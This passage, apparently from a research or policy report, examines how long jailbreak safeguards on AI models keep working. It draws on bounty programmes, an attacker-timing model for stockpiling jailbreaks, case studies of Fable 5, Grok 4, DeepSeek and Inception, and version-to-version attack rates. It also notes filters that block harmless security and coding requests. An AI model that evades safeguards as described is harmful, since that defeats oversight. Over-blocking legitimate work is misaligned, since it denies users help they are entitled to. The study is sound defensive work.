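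Anthropic replies that people with months of work ahead benefit far more from continuing advice, presumably because they can't foresee every problem they will run into. That is plausible for laboratory work, where a failed step raises new questions, but less so for tasks in which the model can produce the finished product, such as software. The company says it has no confident view of how likely the short route is, and it excluded such threats from its main analysis only provisionally. A provider could test the assumption by giving some novices an unguarded model for one day and comparing their progress with that of others who have it for a month.

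### When nobody tells the provider

A response deadline starts when the provider notices the failure, so a jailbreak that stays secret can remain open indefinitely without the provider missing a deadline. The length of the deadline also doesn't help when a fault in the provider's own systems goes unnoticed for months, as with Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats.

Providers try to shorten the detection lag by paying for information. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and ran slower but more capable classifiers over past conversations. It considered a secret jailbreak unlikely to help an attacker for long, because the attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did. This assumption is reasonable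 for an isolated novice but less so where jailbreaks are for sale, because the novice in Clymer and colleagues' model may have almost $30,000, which is more than the bounty.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers in August 2026 with a concrete way for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. It is unclear whether anyone read the message, or when a response deadline would have begun if there had been one.

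Secrecy can also keep a report from reaching other companies. The bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these don't clearly allow someone to report the same jailbreak to a second developer whose model is also vulnerable. One company could then repair its safeguards on schedule while another remained exposed without knowing it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit without signing an agreement, and participants are free to warn other affected companies.

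### Deadlines that nobody enforces

A provider that learns of a jailbreak may still take longer to fix it than it said it would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Gleave has seen this firsthand, since he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers. Outsiders can rarely check, because non-disclosure agreements cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

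Anthropic's 2025 report contained a deadline. If the company learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, a named officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". But the company listed specific measures, such as stronger classifiers, as possibilities "rather than commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rulebook under which it wrote the report, is voluntary, and the company revised it five times between February and July 2026. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a deadline for the coming year if the provider can rewrite it.

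Repair times might instead depend on how dangerous a jailbreak is, which requires a common way of grading them. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it was preparing with industry partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

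- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if no fix will be available soon. A slow repair can therefore make the rating worse, but the draft gives no response time for any level.

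The closest thing to a repair deadline is in Anthropic's announcement of 30 June, which promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" for the most severe class of jailbreaks once the company had confirmed their severity. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise doesn't limit how long confirmation may take, say when the full repair must be ready, or cover less severe jailbreaks. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The deadline in Clymer and colleagues' argument is meant to ensure that the repair comes before the harm, but in this example the harm has already begun.

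Governments can also force companies to respond faster. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 when the company didn't immediately fix a reported jailbreak and disable the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS cites the episode as a reason for a standing process in which officials would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, judge their severity and respond accordingly. It wants faster action on higher risks but doesn't say how fast. A company therefore couldn't derive a response deadline from this proposal either, though it would know that officials might impose one.

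Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, alert every affected company and publish repair times for each model. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Published repair times would let outsiders check a provisional claim if they were measured from when the report arrived and included the slowest repair, which an average could hide. Nine repairs of five days each and one of 90 days average 13.5 days, but in the example above the 90-day repair alone would cut the year's gain from 80% to 54%.

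## The case for waiting longer before counting a gain

A repair deadline helps only after something has visibly gone wrong. Often nothing goes visibly wrong in the first months after a safeguard goes live. This can happen even if the safeguard is weak, so the provider may mistake a quiet start for success. Suppose a first month without serious failures is 95% likely if the safeguard is strong and 90% likely if it is weak. A provider that initially thought the two equally likely should then be only 51% confident that the safeguard is strong (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.90). If a weak safeguard had only a 20% chance of such a month, that confidence would rise to 83%.

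People who favour a long wait think the first case is closer to the truth because capable attackers may be saving their best methods, and because some harms take months to show even when nobody is hiding anything.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, turns the first reason into a small mathematical model. An unused jailbreak may stop working at any time, because the provider may improve its safeguards or someone else may report the same method. But AI models keep getting more capable, so a jailbreak that still works next year could be worth more to an attacker than it is today. If using the jailbreak exposes it, the attacker has to decide when to use it.

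The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value, if it works, is 1 today and rises by 1 each time AI capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is therefore

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Each extra month of waiting adds 1/τ to the value but costs a fraction of about ln 2/h of everything the attacker could expect to gain. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

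1/τ = (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Solving for Δ gives the best delay, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay's figure for τ, 4.3 months, comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. With this τ, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of two months does best to use it immediately. The best delay is about 4.4 months if the half-life is six months, and about 13 months if it is twelve.

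An attacker who waits 13 months accepts a 53% chance that the jailbreak will have stopped working, because waiting raises the jailbreak's expected value by 90%. If the jailbreak's half-life is six months, waiting adds only 22%, so an attacker who needs money soon might not wait.

The margin of error on METR's doubling time (107 to 161 days) changes these delays by only about a month either way. Task length may be a poor measure of criminal value, which is a more serious doubt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which makes the doubling time less certain for the newest models.

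The assumption about value matters more. The essay gives the example of a jailbreak that earns $100 today and $100 more with each doubling, and its author concedes that real growth could be slower or faster. The best delay changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| What a working jailbreak earns | Half-life 2 months | Half-life 6 months | Half-life 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 whenever the attacker uses it | use now | use now | use now |
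| $100 today, $100 more per doubling, up to $200 | use now | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| $100 today, $100 more per doubling | use now | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| $300 today, $100 more per doubling | use now | use now | 4.4 months |
| $100 today, twice as much after each doubling | use now | keep waiting | keep waiting |

In the last row, any jailbreak with a half-life above 4.3 months gains value faster than it decays, so the attacker would never use it. That can't be right for long, because attackers eventually want the money. The $300 row is more useful. It shows that once today's models are already valuable to criminals, the next doubling adds proportionally less, so attackers have less reason to wait. If value does grow linearly, they should start using their saved jailbreaks as models improve.

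The essay also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that providers strengthen their safeguards after seeing an attack. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but doesn't name any. The second assumption is false for some providers, whose new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Attackers have little reason to save a jailbreak for later if the provider won't block it after seeing it used.

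### Who gains from patience

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied this choice for secret ways into computer systems in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They define *persistence* as the chance that a method will still work in the next period if its owner leaves it alone, and *stealth* as the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it. The July 2026 model in effect sets stealth at zero. If stealth were as high as persistence, using the method would not make it less likely to work later, so there would be no reason to wait.

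In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and the owner values next year's gains 10% less than this year's. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.1, the owner should act only when the stakes are 3 or more. If stealth rises to 0.8, the owner should act every year. When the stakes never change, as for criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, the best policy is to start at once and continue for as long as possible. Waiting suits governments better, because a rare crisis can matter far more to them than an ordinary year.

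A provider that hosts an AI model can examine requests, which makes using a jailbreak risky and gives attackers a reason to wait. But the provider can also change the model or its filters at any time, so a saved jailbreak may stop working.

Most attackers are probably closer to the credit card criminals. Public jailbreak attempts have not become more complex over time, according to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025). *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* hypothesizes that large-scale software attackers keep only one reliable exploit for each version of a program. If people who misuse AI are similar, a quiet month may mean that they already have something that works, perhaps on another company's model. The argument about withholding therefore applies mainly to a few capable groups, though these could also do the most damage.

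### How long secrets last in software

The half-life matters most in the July 2026 model, but nobody has measured it well for jailbreaks that have never been used. The nearest evidence comes from software. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 *zero-day exploits*, programs that exploit a flaw with no public fix. One private group supplied the records, which cover 2002 to 2016.

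For 127 of these exploits, the researchers could estimate how long the flaw stayed secret. The median was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55. Others had found and disclosed a quarter of the flaws within 1.51 years, while another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The average of 6.9 years is less reliable than the median, because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended and the researchers had to extrapolate.

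They also found that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. At that rate, the median flaw would stay secret for nearly 12 years, not five. The two figures probably differ because a stockpile includes old flaws that have already survived the risky early period, so 5.7% is a poor guide to how long a new one will stay secret.

If jailbreaks had a half-life of five years, the best delay would be about seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. This is not a forecast. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because the software changes, not because someone finds the flaw. The survival estimates leave out 21 exploits that ordinary code revisions had disabled, so practical lifetimes were shorter than the estimates.

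AI companies also replace their models much more often than most software companies rewrite old code. In the tests of Google's Gemma models, at most 7.9% of successful attacks carried over to another generation. If generations came a year apart, the attacks would have a half-life of about 3.3 months, and the best delay would be about two weeks. But those attacks came from an automated search against particular models, and a more general technique would probably last longer.

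Software flaws may also be staying secret for less time, since AI now helps people find them. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models are finding the same flaw during the embargo period, when developers keep it secret while preparing a repair. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Neither observation is directly comparable with the 5.7%, because reported flaws are probably easier to find than those in a private stockpile. But both suggest that lifetimes from 2002 to 2016 overstate how long flaws stay secret in 2026.

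The software evidence shows more clearly that people hold methods back. Ablon and Bogart describe researchers who keep methods secret to protect an employer's ability to attack, and others who wait until a company stops maintaining a product so that the flaw won't be fixed. One team estimated that half its finished exploits went unused, though often because no customer had asked for them.

### Harms that take months to show

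Slow harms are another reason to wait, and they can occur without an attacker. Suppose a company changes a model so that it treats job applicants with different names more equally. The company can test the model's rankings in a day, but to find out whether employers now hire more fairly, it must wait for them to finish recruiting and then compare results across many firms. If several firms use the same model, each may see only a few odd rejections even though the overall pattern is serious.

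In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that nobody can reliably predict many such harms before release. A system may behave differently in a new setting or when someone connects it to a web browser, and two AI systems may affect each other in ways that neither developer tested. People's habits can also change slowly, so long experiments on online platforms are useful.

Stein and colleagues want governments to link evidence of harm, which providers often lack, to information about where businesses use a model and what people do with it. A hospital or employment regulator may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. Companies have little incentive to share what they know, and outside researchers rarely have access, so the time that harms take to appear is not the only reason for public monitoring.

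Examples from other industries are encouraging but uneven. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or remove it from sale. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reports work best when they lead to a standard corrective action. A government that collected years of AI data without acting on them could therefore expect much less benefit.

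Long monitoring can also expose private conversations, and attackers could learn what works from a detailed record of failures. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. They mention monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would protect ordinary users' privacy but miss harms in private chats.

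This shows why a first month without problems is weak evidence about harms that take a year to develop, but it doesn't establish whether a provider should wait six months or three years.

### Why a longer window may miss the patient attacker

The withholding argument, unlike the argument about slow harms, has the problem that longer monitoring may still miss the attack. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak with a half-life of twelve months on the day an AI model comes out. According to the July 2026 model, the attacker should use it in month 13. A provider that monitors for one month, six months or a full year won't see the jailbreak used. By month 13 the provider may have replaced the AI model, in which case the first attack will be on its successor.

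Extending the window to 14 months would catch this attacker only if the old model were still the best target, but the attacker was waiting for a better one. If capable attackers behave like this, no amount of monitoring on the present model will reveal their methods. A quiet year is then nearly as uninformative about them as a quiet month, so the argument undermines late claims of a safety gain as well as early ones.

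A saved jailbreak also does no damage until its owner uses it. A provider might truthfully report that a change had reduced misuse by 40% over the year, even if several groups had jailbreaks in reserve. But it couldn't infer from that reduction that the safeguard is hard to break, or that the reduction will continue next year.

To learn about hidden methods, the provider has to give capable people a reason to reveal them now. It can pay testers, or reward outsiders, as Anthropic does through its reporting programmes. By a rough estimate from the July 2026 model, with a twelve-month half-life, a jailbreak that would earn $100 today is worth about $190 to someone prepared to wait. A reward of $150 would therefore tempt an impatient criminal but not a patient one. A government's hacking unit might not sell at any price. Even if the provider pays testers, their methods may differ from the hidden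 ones.

### Using a safeguard before claiming that it works

Keeping a useful safeguard switched off while waiting for proof that it lasts would be a mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and a change would prevent 400 of them. If the gain holds steady, a six-month delay allows 2,400 harmful answers that the change would have prevented. Even if the gain halves every two months after release, using the change immediately prevents about 1,000 over the six months. The delay also wouldn't show whether the gain lasts, because nobody can observe how a safeguard performs in real use until it is switched on.

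The provider can turn the safeguard on now and wait to claim that its benefit will last. The drug comparison supports this, since the monitoring that Stein and colleagues describe covers drugs that patients are already taking. The provider can still publish early results, as long as it dates them and doesn't present them as a forecast. A year-long ban on announcements would hide useful information and give companies less reason to build safeguards.

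However, a safeguard can hinder legitimate users from the first day, as when a filter against hacking requests also blocks honest security work. If attackers soon find a way round the filter, it may keep blocking that work after most of its benefit has gone, so the provider needs to keep checking whether it is still worth having.

A claimed safety gain matters most when someone relies on it to take another risk. A company might cite a new filter as its reason for releasing a more capable model or relaxing an older protection. Waiting may keep a useful product from people who would benefit. But if the company goes ahead and the gain fades, users could end up less safe than before the filter existed.

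## How fast attackers get round a fix

How long a provider should wait before relying on a safeguard depends partly on how soon attackers usually get past one. Estimates of that time, including the day or two suggested in headlines, depend on when the count starts and stops. It may start when a company releases a model or when it patches a particular jailbreak. It may stop when one researcher gets one forbidden answer, when the method becomes public, or when misuse returns to its old level. Only the last of these means the safety gain has gone, and it is by far the hardest to observe.

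### Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a few partners for defending computer systems. Because anyone could use Fable 5, it had much stricter filters against hacking. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the system fell back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a request touched on a sensitive subject. Shortly after the release, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round the filters, but Anthropic disputed the claim.

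Researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on 12 June. These barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

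The withdrawal took less than five hours. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison, who was running a script that called the model about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Restoring access took more than eighteen days. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, CAISI tested it, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Steptoe reports that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic had to look for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and report any harmful use.

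Those eighteen days included both repair and negotiation, in unknown proportions, so the case is a poor guide to how long a repair takes. It does show that a company hosting its own model can meet a one-day response deadline if it is willing to switch the model off.

The case also gives little indication of how long the bypass took. The order came three days after the release, but Anthropic doesn't say when the Amazon researchers started work or when they succeeded. If they needed the released model, it took them at most three days and could have taken only an afternoon.

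### How serious was the bypass?

The government cited national security as its reason for the controls. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and bypass their protections against misuse. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

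A senior official also complained that Anthropic's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That is a reason to doubt whether a company will fix the next jailbreak promptly, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous this one was.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. When it ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It believed the Amazon technique had got answers only to requests within that margin, and nothing that would help an attacker.

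Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic asked for her opinion, and says Anthropic didn't pay her. According to Willison, she concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work. She said the test material was open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique could have got from Fable 5 on harder code, because a test with simple flaws can't distinguish an exceptional model from a competent one. The government was worried about the harder cases. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which makes the worry less plausible but doesn't measure what this technique could do.

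### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described the jailbreak as "now addressed". That description is fair for attackers who copy the Amazon method, but the 99% figure doesn't measure whether misuse fell, or by how much.

To get from one to the other, a reader would need two more numbers. Let s be the share of successful misuse that relied on this technique, b the share of those attempts that the patch blocks, and w the share of blocked people who get what they want some other way. The proportional fall in misuse is then

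s × b × (1 − w)

With b at 99%, misuse falls by 99% only if all successful misuse relied on this technique and nobody finds a substitute. If a tenth of successful misuse relied on it and half of the people affected find another way, misuse falls by about 5%. Anthropic published neither of these shares (s and w), and its account gives no rate of actual misuse before or after the patch. There may have been no actual misuse, since the only people known to have used the technique were researchers testing the model.

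Anthropic's view of the jailbreak implies that w is close to 100%. If eight other models could produce the same exploit code, a blocked user could switch to one of them. The user might not even have to switch, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the eight. So if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was harmless, the patch can have prevented little harm. If the government is right, the patch could have prevented more, but someone would still have to show that people were misusing the technique or were about to.

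Anthropic says that the information in the remaining 1% of cases isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. If that's right, an attacker gains little from repeated attempts, even if one gets through. Someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt independently had a 1% chance. The company also acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

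The period in which this patch could fail began on 1 July and has no good end date. In July someone claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but withheld it. The claim concerned a different and much broader failure, so even if true, it wouldn't show whether the Amazon technique had started working again.

### Jailbreaks older than the model

The fastest bypasses reported in the news often rely on existing methods. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the security company NeuralTrust had jailbroken it two days later, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. NeuralTrust combined a method of its own, an account of which had appeared on 23 June, with one that Microsoft had described in April 2024. The combination succeeded in 67% of attempts at one forbidden topic, 50% at a second and 30% at a third.

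The two days measure how soon a company that already had a method tried it on a new model. xAI hadn't announced a fix for either method, so the case doesn't show how long it takes to defeat a fix. But xAI had more than a year to prepare for the older method and about two weeks for the newer one, and the model was still vulnerable to the two together.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme example. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), it refused every plainly worded harmful request. But a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks that the researchers prepared themselves took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

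Here the bypass existed before the release, so the time from release to bypass is zero. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to deal with a publicly known weakness. They add that DeepSeek publishes its models' files, so it can't repair the copies that other people already run. That is true, but the team tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. The result therefore shows that the provider had left a known weakness unfixed, but not how long a filter would have lasted.

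A better test is a jailbreak that a company says it has dealt with. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reports one such case. A security researcher working with a group at Carnegie Mellon University found seven jailbreaks for various language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, the researcher retried one of them, called Inception, and says exactly the same prompts still worked.

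If that account is right, replaying a single known attack showed that the label was wrong. But iGuRu.gr doesn't say when Anthropic applied the label, so we can't calculate how long any fix lasted. Anthropic may never have fixed the jailbreak, or it may have blocked it and then lost the protection in a later model. The result may also depend on something as small as the date in the model's instructions, which can by itself determine whether an old jailbreak works. These possibilities call for different remedies, and only a series of dated replays, starting on the day of the fix, could distinguish them.

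The same jailbreak, Inception, also shows why one company's patch may do little for overall safety. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that coordinates warnings about software flaws, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek among the services affected, and the prompts that work on each are almost identical. If Anthropic alone had fixed the flaw properly, an attacker could have used the same prompts on another service within minutes.

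### When the next version is weaker

A gain can also disappear when the provider releases a new version, even if attackers make no new effort. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had another AI model attack them using 7,826 harmful requests.

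All three models faced two kinds of attack. In one, the attacking model tried many rewordings of a request, using the target's replies to choose the next. In the other, it made one attempt to reword the request persuasively. Five AI models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
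|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Search through many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Search, counting only answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attacks succeeded half as often against Fable 5 as against its predecessor, but the success rate against Fable 5.1 was higher than it had been before Fable 5. Anyone who had called the first change a lasting improvement in Anthropic's models would have been wrong by the next release.

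Part of the difference comes from how often each model answered. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, but when it did answer, a search broke it almost as often as it broke Opus 4.8. If a provider made such a model less evasive to please its customers, attacks would succeed more often even if nothing else changed. With persuasion, however, the gap between the models remains when only answered attempts are counted.

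The comparison has one serious weakness, which is that the attacker changed. Franco attacked the first two models with one version of the open model Qwen, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one. A better attacker would make any target look worse. Franco replies that this should affect both kinds of attack about equally, but the rise was much larger for persuasion. That reply is not entirely convincing, because persuasion relies on a single rewording and can't recover from a clumsy first attempt as a search can, so a more skilful writer might improve it most. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done so. Franco treats the direction of the change as defensible and its size as uncertain.

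The overall rates also don't show some improvements. Search attacks on child-safety topics succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, a fall that a stronger attacker can't explain. In cybersecurity, the success rate for both attacks together was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 kept most of the gain. But the success rate for persuasion on topics such as fraud and economic crime rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. On these figures, a provider could claim that its protection against hacking had lasted, but not that its models had become steadily harder to jailbreak.

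About half of the successful searches against both Fable models succeeded at the first step, so attackers who got through usually did so quickly. Most requests failed however long the search continued. A report could therefore correctly describe the same model as broken within minutes or as resisting more than nine attacks in ten.

Other companies' models show the same uneven progress. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen for misclassifying text altered to mislead them, giving in to jailbreaks, and making things up, and found that updates didn't consistently help. A later version of GPT-3.5, for example, resisted jailbreaks better than an earlier one but did worse on the other two. In the fresh attack searches on Google's Gemma models, a newer generation was also easier to break than the one before.

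Such studies compare versions under attack in a laboratory, usually testing each for a short period, so they can't show how long any version resisted real attackers. They do show that a later date or higher version number is no evidence that an earlier gain remains.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

The cases so far come from researchers who set out to break safeguards. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (July 2025), a study of more than two million real conversations, is less alarming. Some of the conversations came from jailbreaking communities and others from general chatbots. The study measured the complexity of users' messages in several ways, including how varied the vocabulary was and how far the text could be compressed.

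Jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversation, and they didn't become more complex over time. Users' messages stayed about equally toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic. The researchers take this as evidence against an arms race in which each new defence provokes a cleverer attack. They think the limits of human ingenuity constrain attackers, and that defences have kept improving.

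This is the best available evidence that safety gains can last. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably use methods they have read about rather than invent their own, and they may give up if those methods fail. A patch against well-known methods could therefore keep working against most users for years, even if a specialist gets past it in a day. The safety gain from such a patch would fall at first and then level off.

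A jailbreak doesn't need complicated wording to work. By Moussouris's account, the Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 the kind of thing programmers ask every day. Their requests would not have stood out on a measure of vocabulary or compressibility. If attackers moved from long, strange prompts to short, ordinary ones, average complexity might stay level or fall while their success rate rose.

Toxicity scores have a similar problem, because the software that produces them mostly detects insults, threats and obscenity. A model that stopped producing abuse but calmly explained a dangerous procedure would score as an improvement. A falling score is therefore fairly direct evidence of a gain on harassment, but hardly any evidence of one on weapons or hacking.

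The most capable attackers may also be missing from the data. Somebody with a valuable jailbreak has good reason to keep it out of any conversation that researchers can read. Even if a few such people were included, they would barely affect the average, because twenty skilled attackers with one conversation each would make up only 0.001% of two million. The study also ended before 2026, when AISI announced its automated method for generating universal jailbreaks, and a limit on human ingenuity matters less if jailbreaks can be generated automatically.

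The conversation study and the laboratory results can both be right, because the study describes what large numbers of people usually do, while the laboratory results show what a few can do when they try. The conversation study gives some support to a provider's claim that ordinary users are committing less abuse. It doesn't support a claim of protection against a rare catastrophe, because that harm might need only one of the twenty.

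### What happens after a software fix or a police raid

Computer security has longer records than AI safety of what happens after a fix. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sometimes publish security fixes that close only part of a flaw. It has usually taken people 50 to 200 days to discover that a fix was incomplete. A provider monitoring a comparable patch would see most failures within seven months but would miss most of them if it stopped after one.

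The comparison is loose. The Linux range describes when somebody noticed that a fix was incomplete, which may be well after an attacker did. It also leaves out incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed yet. Anyone can read the Linux source code to see exactly what a fix changed, whereas an outsider can study a chatbot's new classifier only by sending it requests. That could make a flawed AI patch last longer. But trying a new request takes seconds and needs no programming skill, which could make the patch fail sooner.

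Unlike any of the AI cases, police action against criminal websites comes with a measure of harm before and after. Some websites sell *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Since December 2022, police in several countries have seized large numbers of these sites. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied the effects using visits to the sites, millions of attack records, and discussions among the people who ran and used them.

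Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, with a median delay of one day, but the new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks. The operation would have looked like a failure if the researchers had only checked whether the sites came back.

The service was back within a day, but the harm took weeks to return to its earlier level. With AI, someone may likewise bypass a patch long before the safety gain disappears, because other people still have to hear about the new method, believe that it works and learn to use it. Judging the patch by the number of days to the first bypass would therefore understate its benefit.

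Six weeks is still short. If attacks fell by 30% for six weeks and then returned to their old level, the average reduction over a year would be about 3.5%, but a report after one month would have put the reduction at 30%.

The second wave of seizures was less successful. All the sites came back, with a median delay of two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The site owners may have been better prepared by then. If attackers learn from each fix how to recover from the next, a provider can't assume that later patches will last as long as its first. In the discussions, however, Vu and colleagues found signs of a cumulative effect, as users felt less safe and some owners left the business.

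Jailbreaks could recover faster than these websites did. A customer of an attack service has to find the new address and risk money on it, while anyone can copy a working prompt for free. A chatbot user can also switch to another company's model. But many people who misuse chatbots have little at stake and may not bother to look for a new jailbreak. The six-week figure is a reason to monitor beyond the first month, but not an estimate of how long a jailbreak patch will last.

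### The times side by side

| Case | Counting starts | Counting stops | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | Government order over a reported bypass, 12 June | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | Release, 9 July 2025 | NeuralTrust's successful jailbreak | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Release | Working jailbreak already public | None |
| Inception jailbreak on Claude | Anthropic marks it "resolved", date unknown | Researcher reports that it works, November 2026 | Unknown |
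| Linux kernel | Incomplete security fix | Someone finds the remaining flaw | Mostly 50 to 200 days |
| DDoS websites, first wave | Police seizure | Site returns under a new address (over half did) | Median of 1 day |
| DDoS attacks, first wave | Police seizures | Number of attacks recovers | About 6 weeks at most |

The short times mostly measure how long the first attacker took to succeed, and only the last row measures how long harm took to return, so averaging them would be a mistake. Treating the AI cases as typical would also be a mistake, because the table includes them only because they failed. The press rarely reports that a model has gone eight months without being jailbroken, and it gives the fastest failures the most attention.

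A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose attackers get round safeguards at a steady rate, so that half fail within some period, and journalists write only about those that fail within a month of release.

| Time in which half of all safeguards fail | Share that fail within a month | Median time in the news stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 29% | 14 days |
| 6 months | 11% | 15 days |
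| 5 years | 1% | 15 days |

News stories about failed safeguards would look almost the same whether safeguards typically lasted two months or five years, so even a large collection of them would reveal almost nothing about the typical lifetime. The useful number is the share of safeguards that fail, and calculating it requires a list of all safeguards, including those that held.

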